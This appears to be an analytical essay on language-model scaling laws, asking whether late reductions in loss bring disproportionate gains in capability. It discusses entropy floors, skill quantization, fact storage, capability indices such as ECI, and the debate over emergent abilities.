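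A loss floor fitted to models that see a fixed number of preceding tokens applies only to that context length. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that a model can use distant text only once it has enough training data to distinguish faint long-range correlations from noise. On their measurements, doubling the usable context takes roughly three and a half times the data. They think additional data lowers the loss mainly by lengthening the usable context, but they could test this only over a few dozen tokens.

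### The floor depends on the predictor

Knowledge makes text more predictable. Teahan and Cleary's program used counts of short letter sequences to predict the last chapter of the Jefferson biography. It needed 2.40 bits per character when it started with no data, and 1.60 for the same chapter after processing the rest of the biography and five more volumes by the same author.

Computing power matters just as much. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) illustrates this with hashes. A hash function scrambles a text into a string of fixed length. Computing a text's hash is easy, but with a good function, the only feasible way to recover an unknown text from its hash is to try one candidate after another. Some web pages contain a hash followed by the text that produced it. The person who made the page only had to compute the hash from the text, but a program that predicts the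 page from left to right would have to work out the text from the hash.

Suppose the text is one of about a trillion equally likely passages, so its entropy is 40 bits, and the hash is 256 bits long. The passage determines the hash, so the pair also has an entropy of 40 bits. The table shows the total loss of three predictors.

| What the predictor can do | Passage first, then hash | Hash first, then passage |
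|---|---|---|
| Cannot compute the hash | 296 bits | 296 bits |
| Can compute the hash of one passage | 40 bits | 296 bits |
| Can compute the hashes of all trillion passages | 40 bits | 40 bits |

A predictor that cannot compute the hash has to treat it as 256 random bits. The most powerful predictor can list every possible hash in advance, so it loses only 40 bits on the hash and then knows the passage for certain. A language model does a limited amount of calculation before each token, which rules out a search of that kind. For any group of predictors with limited resources, the lowest possible loss is

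H(P) + the smallest KL(P‖Q) that any of them can reach.

A scaling law fitted to such models estimates this sum, which can be well above the entropy of the text.

Yudkowsky also concludes that predicting human text can require more intelligence than writing it. Scientists fill in a results table by running the experiment and copying the numbers, but a model that predicts the table has to foresee how the experiment came out. Similarly, a writer may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict at reading speed. Yudkowsky was answering people who believe that a system trained on human text can never become more capable than the people who wrote it.

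A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed that this belief is wrong but objected to the argument. The commenter said that knowing a task's difficulty has no upper limit does little to help predict what a limited system will learn from it. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and doing so perfectly would require understanding everything observable in the universe. Models and brains both have to use their limited resources where they improve predictions most, and a model would waste them by trying to reverse hashes.

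The objection weakens the depth claim. Some of the loss above the entropy floor would take superhuman ability to remove, but part of it can never be removed, and removing another part would be useless. The results table is the more promising case, because a model that could forecast experiments would be valuable. Even there, we can't tell from the remaining loss whether further training would teach a model to forecast results or only to recognize more published ones.

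### People against models at next-token prediction

Branwen's figure of 0.7 bits for human performance suggests a landmark, the point at which a model predicts text as well as a person. On next-token prediction, the task they train on, models passed that point long ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each next token in random web text. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

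Accuracy counts only the top guess, so a second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, but comparing the true token with each alternative gives the same information. For example, if there are only two alternatives, and a person judges one to be twice as likely as the true token and the other equally likely, the true token's probability is 1/(1 + 2 + 1), or 25 percent. The 54 participants made such comparisons without knowing which token was the true one. The team sampled the alternatives from GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model, and used the sample to estimate the full sum in the denominator. People had a higher estimated perplexity than GPT-2 small.

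The second result is weaker because people are poor at expressing their beliefs as probabilities, some participants found the scoring confusing, and the interface offered only eleven levels of confidence. The accuracy test avoids those problems, though unfamiliar tokens may have lowered people's scores. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. They still thought it very unlikely that even the best human could beat the larger models.

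GPT-2 was nevertheless a much worse writer than any of the people it beat. Human-level loss, averaged over ordinary text, therefore does not imply human-level competence. There was a hint of this in 1996, when Teahan and Cleary's program, after training on related text, reached 1.73 bits per character on the passage that Cover and King had used. The program had no grasp of meaning, yet it did better than the weakest human bettor, who scored 1.90.

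Shlegeris and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the difference between prediction and writing. A writer needs one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, using clues unrelated to whether the text makes sense. A vast memory for names and facts also helps in predicting web text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise suggests that the models' greater knowledge may explain the result, and adds that a model that predicts well may still plan poorly.

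These explanations suggest the best defense of Branwen's argument. He imagined a model that could predict *every* text as well as a person, and a model can beat people on average without doing that. Suppose a model beats a person by 0.5 bits on 99 tokens out of 100 because of its memory and its knowledge of word frequencies, but loses by 10 bits on the hundredth, which requires an inference. The model is still ahead by about 0.4 bits per token on average, even though it cannot make the inference.

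GPT-3 was far better than people at predicting web text as a whole, but there is some evidence that it was worse on the words that depend most on understanding. LAMBADA is a collection of passages in which guessing one particular word requires a broad understanding of the context. OpenAI put human perplexity on it at about 1 to 2, compared with 3 for GPT-3, although Shlegeris and colleagues suspect that the human figure was an educated guess. A model that also matched people on those words would be much stronger evidence for Branwen's view, but measuring its average loss would not be enough to tell whether it did.

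## What models learn as the loss gets low

If the depth claim is right, a model's late improvement should be mostly in reasoning and modelling the world. Experiments support this only partly. Models learn code and long-range dependencies later than ordinary prose, but they also learn rare names and dates late, and extra size helps most clearly with storing such facts.

### Skills in order of frequency

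Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how a smooth loss curve could hide the learning of many separate abilities. They suppose that predicting text requires a huge number of small, indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call *quanta*. One quantum might retrieve a fact, and another might continue a numbered list. Later papers often call all of them skills, facts included. The theory makes three assumptions:

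- A model either has a skill or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which skills it has.
- A model learns the most useful skills first, meaning those that help to predict text most often.
- The frequencies follow a power law, so the share of tokens that depend on the kth most common skill is proportional to k^−(a+1).

Suppose each token depends on exactly one skill, and the loss on that token is B before the model learns the skill and A afterwards. A model with the n most common skills then has a loss of

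L(n) = A + (B − A) × (share of tokens that depend on skills beyond the nth).

That share is proportional to the sum of k^−(a+1) over all k greater than n. An integral approximates the sum and gives n^−a ÷ a, so

L(n) − A ∝ n^−a.

A is the floor, and the reducible loss falls as a power of the number of skills. To halve it, a model needs 2^(1/a) times as many skills. Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a is also the exponent on model size in the scaling law. That exponent is 0.34 in the Chinchilla fit, so halving the reducible loss takes about 7.7 times as many skills. The table starts from a model with an arbitrary 1,000 skills.

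| Reducible loss | Skills learned | Tokens that depend on the newest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 in 37,000 |
| 50% | 7,700 | 1 in 570,000 |
| 25% | 59,000 | 1 in 8.8 million |
| 12.5% | 450,000 | 1 in 130 million |

The last halving removes a quarter as much loss as the first but brings 59 times as many new skills. If capability means the number of skills, the rate claim is true in this theory. But each new skill helps with fewer tokens than the one before. If skills are weighted by how often they are used in text, the gain in capability is exactly proportional to the fall in loss. Late skills therefore bring a disproportionate gain only if their value to people declines more slowly than their frequency in text. That is plausible for spotting an unusual bug in a program, but much less plausible for knowing the birthplace of a minor footballer.

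Skills grow quickly as loss falls, but more slowly than compute. Halving the reducible loss gives a model 7.7 times the skills, but on the Chinchilla fit it takes nearly 90 times the compute.

The factor of 7.7 is also very sensitive to the exponent. On Pythia, a family of open research models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083, which would make the factor more than 4,000. But they seem to have fitted the total loss without subtracting a floor, so their exponent isn't comparable with 0.34.

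The theory also predicts how loss falls with more data. If a model must encounter a skill some fixed number of times before learning it, the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(a+1)), where D is the amount of text. The reducible loss then falls with an exponent of a/(a+1), which is 0.25 for a = 0.34, compared with Chinchilla's fitted value of 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern more generally, in which the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that repeating the same text creates no new rare skills, so on this theory a developer who runs out of fresh text cannot reach the rarest skills through more passes over old text.

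Michaud and colleagues showed that the mechanism can work on a problem they built to fit it. They trained small networks on 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to determine whether three particular digits of a 100-digit binary string contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, but the average loss over all 500 tasks fell along a smooth power law.

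Real skills are unlikely to be so separate. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent contributions and ignores how some build on others. It also describes a theoretical result by Arora and Goyal, in which a fall in loss improves a model's competence at combinations of skills as well as at single ones. Counting only single skills could therefore underestimate the gain. A model with 1,000 skills has about 500,000 pairs, and one with 7,700 has about 30 million, although most pairs would rarely be useful together.

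None of this settles the depth claim, because the theory doesn't specify which skills are rare. The 450,000th skill could be a method of proof or knowing the year a bridge opened.

### Which predictions improve late

Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens to see whether real text behaves like the 500 tasks. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Near-zero losses were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. Most of the average loss came from a minority of tokens with high losses, roughly 5 to 10 bits each.

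The loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting tokens of the second kind depends on many skills at once. But they call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest" and concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 well-predicted tokens by how the smallest model seemed to predict them. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. This is weak support for the theory because the method's uncertainty is at least 0.2.

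The most detailed evidence on the order of learning comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They did more than 110 training runs, with models of up to about 6 billion parameters. In the main run, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. For each test token, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss during training and counted the token as learned at the curve's midpoint.

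On average, the model learned tokens from books, academic papers and general web pages first. Mathematics and factual material came next, then explicit reasoning and question answering, and finally code. The model also learned tokens later if they were rare or if predicting them well required a long stretch of preceding text.

This is the best direct support for the depth claim, but it doesn't separate depth from rarity. The model might learn code late because code is hard, because it was a small part of the training text, or because its conventions differ from those of prose. Results also varied widely around the average within each kind of text. When the model learned a token, the typical fall in loss was within 5 percent of the overall median for all seven kinds of text. The model learned reasoning tokens later, but the typical reduction in their loss was no larger.

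Wang and colleagues used their learning times to select documents with many tokens that a model was about to learn, and gave those documents more weight in the next phase of training. The validation loss fell 11 percent faster, which suggests that the fitted curves describe something real about how the model learns. A developer can therefore change what a model learns next by reweighting its training data, so the order that Wang and colleagues found depends partly on their mix of text. Frontier models are much larger and train on different mixtures, so they may learn these kinds of text in another order.

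### The space that facts take up

Facts are a strong candidate for what models still have to learn when loss is low, because most facts can't be worked out by reasoning. If a text says that a certain museum opened in 1907, a model has to have memorized the year or guess it.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many such facts a network can store. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace. They chose nearly all of these details at random, so they could calculate how many bits of information a model needed to store to answer as accurately as it did. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times.

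At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined. Training on ordinary web text uses that capacity poorly, however. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, the models' capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. With a source label in front of the useful text, it fell by only a factor of 2.

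In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. The two limits differ partly because storing a string is different from storing a fact that a model can retrieve when asked. On real text, the models memorized specific passages until they reached their capacity. When trained on more text than that, they memorized less of each passage and relied more on general patterns.

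The second finding supports the depth claim. The largest models that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, but they mention one with 8 billion whose training text took up around 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/2,000 of the text. It cannot get a low loss by memorizing, so it has to find patterns that many passages share. But those patterns include grammar, style and stock phrases as well as reasoning, and the experiment does not separate them.

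### Knowledge and reasoning

Shrinking a trained model gives a rough idea of what its last parameters contribute. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) removed increasing shares of the weights from models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. The table gives the largest share they could remove before average accuracy dropped by more than 5 percent of its original value.

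| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Answering factual questions from memory | 30–40% |
| Answering from a passage in the prompt | 50–60% |
| Learning a simple rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Accepting a passage that contradicts a known fact | 70% |

As models shrank, they lost the ability to recall facts well before the ability to use information in the prompt. Jin and colleagues found the same difference when they compared separately trained models of different sizes. If growing a model resembles shrinking it in reverse, the last parameters mainly add facts, contrary to the depth claim. But the tasks that relied on the prompt were simple, such as copying an answer or separating two groups of points. They did not include long proofs or large programs, which might also need the extra parameters.

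In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine fixed compute budgets, so within each budget a larger model was trained on less text. They looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss on the correct answers to 19 sets of questions and programming tasks.

Roberts and colleagues found that larger models trained on less data did better on knowledge questions, while smaller models trained on more data did better on code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning. This difference could have arisen because the training text contained more factual material than code, so they varied the share of each and compared the two skills at equal shares. Knowledge still needed more parameters. They attribute this to code compressing better than facts, since a few rules cover many programs.

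So two developers could spend the same compute and reach similar losses, but end up with models that have different strengths. Changing the test text also moved the best model size, by more than 30 percent at the smallest budget and by more than 10 percent at the three largest. The largest budget was only about a two-hundredth of Chinchilla's, so the exact figures may differ for current models.

Evidence from much larger models points the same way. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models, including the leading commercial ones, on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. For example, models had to say when an institution opened, or name a computer scientist's field and one real piece of that person's work. Among 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91 percent of the variation in accuracy. Li's figures imply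 a gain in accuracy of about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

At a given size, newer models recalled about as many of the facts as older ones. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a given size rose by about 2 percentage points a month. Developers have evidently found ways to fit better reasoning, but not more facts, into the same number of parameters.

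Even the largest models still have many facts to learn. One with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify the field and work of researchers with 10 to 50 citations. Some of the reduction in loss from further scaling will therefore come from learning such facts. Li's comparison does not show how much, because it measures answers, not loss. The science scores also come from models that had already been post-trained, which may account for much of their improvement.

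### Where the power law comes from

Whether late training adds new skills or sharpens old ones depends partly on why loss follows a power law. One family of theories attributes the power law to properties of language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Zipf's law implies Heaps' law, which says that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. If the total information in the text also grows this way, limits on data, parameters and compute produce a scaling law. The paper does not explain why the information in language would grow this way.

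Wang and colleagues propose an answer based on how complex patterns combine simpler ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each level of complexity has 10 times as many patterns as the level below, and that each pattern is 20 times rarer. Each level then accounts for half as many tokens as the one before. A model that masters one more level learns 10 times as many patterns and halves its reducible loss, so the loss falls as a power law in the number of patterns learned, with an exponent of 0.30. In this account the rare patterns are the complex ones, as the depth claim requires, although there are exceptions such as an obscure date, which is rare but not complex.

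Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent for data without assuming separate skills. They start from their argument that more data lets a model use more distant text. If the correlation between tokens n positions apart weakens as n^−β, and chance correlations in a sample of P tokens are about P^−1/2, the usable context grows as P^(1/(2β)). The reducible loss falls as the context length to the power −γ, so it falls with data as

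P^(−γ/(2β)).

They measured an exponent of roughly 0.15 for Wikipedia articles, and the losses of the small models they trained followed the predicted slope closely. This account fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models learn to predict tokens with long-range dependencies late. It is weaker support for the idea that models also learn reasoning late, since a distant passage may only supply a name.

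Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that the power laws come mainly from the design of the networks. A network has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere, causing an error inversely proportional to the network's width. Its layers mostly make similar small corrections whose errors average out, leaving a second error inversely proportional to depth. The function that turns the network's outputs into probabilities slows learning as predictions become confident, so a third error falls as training time to the power −1/3.

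For a network with well-chosen proportions, the first two errors together fall as the number of parameters to the power −1/3, close to Chinchilla's 0.34. Fitting the exponents separately to about 200 of the Chinchilla results gave 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data, against predictions of 1, 1 and 0.33. Liu compares the features to gases in a bottle, which are all present from the start and which training compresses together. Halving the part of the loss due to model size still takes about eight times the parameters, but the extra parameters make existing features clearer and need not add new skills. In that case, the calculation of 7.7 times as many skills has no basis, although the loss curve looks the same.

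An experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against the strongest version of this view, that the tasks in the data don't affect the shape of the curve. They trained a small network on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. It learned the short ones first, and its loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of following a power law. In that case, the frequency of easy and hard problems did affect the shape of the curve. But the network only had to predict one answer from 23 possibilities, which is far simpler than predicting language, so Liu's explanation could still hold for large language models.

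Liu suggests that models with the same loss may differ in what they can do. Increasing width and increasing depth can lead to the same loss, but the wider model may be better at recalling knowledge and the deeper one at reasoning.

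## What counts as a disproportionate gain

The rate claim is that capability rises faster per unit of loss near the entropy floor. Testing it requires a scale on which equal distances represent equal differences in capability. Most measures of AI models reliably show only the models' order, not how far apart they are. An analyst can therefore stretch or squeeze parts of the scale, without changing the order, until progress seems to speed up or slow down.

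### One set of results, three curves

Suppose four models take a test of tasks that each take a person ten minutes. Model A completes 50 percent of the tasks, B 75 percent, C 90 percent and D 96.4 percent. Their odds of success are 1, 3, 9 and 27 to 1. Suppose also that a model's odds on a task are inversely proportional to the task's length. Model B has odds of 3 to 1 on ten-minute tasks, so it has even odds on 30-minute tasks.

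| Model | Accuracy | Log-odds | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 10 minutes |
| B | 75% | 1.10 | 30 minutes |
| C | 90% | 2.20 | 90 minutes |
| D | 96.4% | 3.30 | 270 minutes |

All three columns describe the same test results, but the trend depends on the measure. Progress slows in accuracy, with gains of 25, 15 and 6 points. It is steady in log-odds and accelerates in task length, with gains of 20, 60 and 180 minutes.

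The choice of scale for loss raises a similar problem. Suppose the models have losses of 2.00, 1.80, 1.70 and 1.65 nats, and the entropy floor is 1.60. Their reducible losses are then 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 nats, halving at each step. Subtracting the floor doesn't change the number of nats between two models, so the gain per nat is the same for total and reducible loss. Taking the logarithm of the reducible loss does change the comparison, because the steps of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 nats then count as equal.

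| Gain at each step | Per nat of loss | Per halving of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (points) | 125, 150, 129 | 25, 15, 6 |
| Log-odds | 5.5, 11, 22 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 |
| Task length (minutes) | 100, 600, 3,600 | 20, 60, 180 |

The rate claim is defined per nat. For these models it holds for log-odds and task length, but the gain in accuracy per nat rises and then falls. Log-odds plotted against the logarithm of the reducible loss form a straight line, so a reader may conclude that nothing unusual happens near the floor, even though the gain in log-odds per nat is increasing there.

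Even that straight line depends on the assumed floor of 1.60. If the true floor is 1.50, the three steps remove 40, 33 and 25 percent of the reducible loss, and the log-odds curve bends upward. Estimates of the Chinchilla floor differ by slightly more than 0.10.

Whether this matters depends on how the measurements are used. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki in which each lab would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. A lab would need only an ordering to check whether a model had crossed a limit, but it would need some idea of how much capability lies between the limits to decide how far apart to put them.

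Real benchmarks have the same problem. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which random guessing scores 25 percent. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, GPT-3 43.9, GPT-4 86.4 and GPT-4.1 90.2, and scores much above 93 percent are impossible without cheating because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. In raw points, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 is a third as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. On a log-odds scale with a floor of 25 percent and a ceiling of 93, it is about 80 percent as large. With a ceiling of 92, it is slightly larger than the earlier step. Log-odds stretch differences near the ceiling, so a small error in estimating the ceiling can change which step looks larger.

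### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark covers both weak and strong models, because the weak ones score near zero on hard tests and the strong ones get nearly everything right on easy tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method developed to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

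score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. They are WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

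| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The formula also works in reverse:

C = D + ln(score/(1 − score))/α.

A score of 59 percent on WeirdML and a score of 72 percent on ARC-AGI each correspond to a capability of about 150. Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. Epoch AI can compare two models that never took the same test if other models took both of their tests. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the extremes provide little information about its capability.

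The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-5 is therefore not 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 23 degrees Celsius is not 15 percent hotter than 20. But Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with ECI scores. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

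The equal spacing comes from the formula. Define a new quantity K = 2^(C/5), which doubles whenever C rises by 5 points. The index can be rewritten in terms of K without changing a single predicted score:

score/(1 − score) = (K of the model ÷ K of the benchmark)^(7.2α).

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Over the same period, K has grown about sevenfold a year. Steady progress in C and exponential progress in K fit the benchmark scores equally well.

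A straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent fits the data about as well as the S-shaped curve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, the straight line explained 86.8 percent of the variation in scores, against 86.4 percent for the S-curve. On a single benchmark, the two space models very differently. The steps between the four invented models are equal on the S-curve but 25, 15 and 6 on the straight line. With many overlapping benchmarks the choice matters less, because most models fall in the middle range of some test, where the S-curve is nearly straight too.

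Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts their capability scores to time horizons. Their scores, which use a different unit from the published index, are 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.51 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The step from o3 to GPT-5 is 13 percent of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The formula converts the three scores to about 4, 108 and 181 minutes, which makes the same step 41 percent of the distance.

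People's impressions do not show which spacing is right. Ho and colleagues note that many people were less impressed by the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although their scale puts the later jump at about 1.0 units and the earlier one at about 0.6. They suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, or that sparse data on older models makes the early scores unreliable.

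On this scale, the rate claim follows from two other regularities. Ho and colleagues found that capability appears to grow linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Under a power-law scaling law, the logarithm of the reducible loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute. If both patterns hold, each halving of the reducible loss adds the same number of points. Each halving also removes half as many nats as the one before, so the gain per nat doubles each time. This supports the rate claim only to the extent that the spacing of the scale is informative. If capability were measured by average accuracy on a fixed test, the gain per nat would eventually fall.

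### Whether any scale is the right one

A skeptic can conclude that there is no correct scale for AI capability. A test score measures capability only to the extent that the score reflects the skill tested and the skill reflects what people care about. Loose connections are good enough for ranking, but not for measuring how much better one model is than another. Other things being equal, a cook who chops twice as fast is probably a better cook, but not twice as good, and the same goes for a model that answers twice as many questions. Loss has this problem too, even though its unit is exact, because the unit measures prediction rather than capability.

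A trend on a capability scale can also come from the choice of tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40 percent that October. Epoch AI links the change to the rise of reasoning models. But around the same time, researchers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which those models are especially good. If the new tests separate strong models more sharply than the old ones did, some of the acceleration may be an artifact of the tests. The agreement with METR is weak confirmation if METR's harder tasks have the same effect.

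The best reply is that some scales matter in themselves. Hours of work replaced, money earned and problems solved all have natural units and a true zero. If one model saves a company 100 hours of work a week and its successor saves 300, we can say that the successor saves three times as much without using a statistical model. We can then test whether late reductions in loss bring disproportionate gains by measuring the hours, dollars or solutions gained per nat.

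Time horizons give strange results when taken literally as a scale of this kind for capability, even though their unit is working time. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. On that scale, the one upgrade added 426 minutes, more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Hours on a test also don't convert directly into hours saved at work. As horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and early 2026, METR's studies of programmers found effects ranging from a slowdown of about 20 percent to a speedup of about 20 percent.

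Revenue is an imperfect measure of capability because it also depends on prices, competitors, regulation and how quickly customers reorganize their work, so the same model can earn far more in its second year than in its first. Counting solved problems is also imperfect, because the result depends on which problems are on the list and a famous conjecture counts the same as a homework exercise.

The reply still succeeds, but it makes the rate claim testable only for a specific quantity, and the answer for one quantity may not hold for another. The claim that late reductions in loss bring disproportionate gains in "capability" is too vague to be true or false unless the quantity is specified.

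### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

The long dispute over *emergent abilities* is largely about the scales used to measure them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined them as abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then their scores jumped. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, jumped similarly at about 10²³ operations. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, but Google's PaLM beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

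In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mostly from the scoring. Suppose an answer has k tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a grader gives credit only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent,

chance of a fully correct answer = p^k.

Since p = e^(−L), where L is the loss per answer token, the chance can also be written as e^(−kL). The table shows how this chance changes as L falls in equal steps.

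| Loss per answer token (nats) | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For one-token answers, the score rises almost evenly as loss falls. For 20-token answers, the first 0.3 nats of reduction add about 14 points and the last 0.1 adds 86. All-or-nothing scoring therefore makes the rate claim true by arithmetic, without the model gaining any new skill at the end. The acceleration disappears on a logarithmic scale, because each 0.1-nat reduction multiplies the 20-token score by the same factor of 7.4.

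The loss in this example is measured on the test answers, and its floor is zero because a sum has only one right answer. The average loss on general text can fall without any improvement in arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that errors are not really independent. A model that has learned to carry digits tends to get the whole sum right, so p^k can underestimate its score.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four GPT-3 models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under exact-match scoring, performance on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition jumped for answers of four or five digits as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. The small models seemed unable to do the arithmetic partly because the tests had too few questions.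 A model with a 0.03 percent chance of success gets about one question in 3,000 right, so it will nearly always score zero on a test of 100 questions. With more questions, every model scored above chance.

Multiple-choice tests can create jumps in scores even when the answer is a single letter. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 49 to 51 percent on a question with two options, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. Exact-match and multiple-choice scoring together accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored LaMDA's probabilities instead of its chosen answers, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

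Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that users often need the whole answer to be right. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, he wrote, and any rule for giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary. He agreed that a smoother measure would be very useful if it could predict when the exact-match score would rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Wei and colleagues had already found in 2022 that the loss on correct answers improved in small models whose scores were still near chance, but this did not let them predict the jump in scores.

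Continuous scoring smooths some jumps but leaves others, as the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes. Wei shows that when models convert text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling, even the loss on the correct answers has a sharp kink. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also found tipping points under continuous scoring.

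Most of the disagreement disappears once people specify which quantity they mean by "gain." A program that works only if 20 tokens are all correct does become useful late and quickly. But that jump in usefulness is poor evidence that the model has begun to reason in a new way, because steady improvement on each token produces the same curve. All-or-nothing tasks therefore support the value and rate claims where users need complete answers, but not the depth claim.

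### The comparison with human beings

Beren Millidge, in *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, looks for a similar effect in people. Human brains vary in volume by less than a factor of two. Under the Chinchilla fit, doubling a model's parameters reduces the part of the loss due to model size by only about 21 percent. If brains follow a similar law, people should differ very little in ability, yet some make scientific discoveries and others struggle with simple intellectual tasks.

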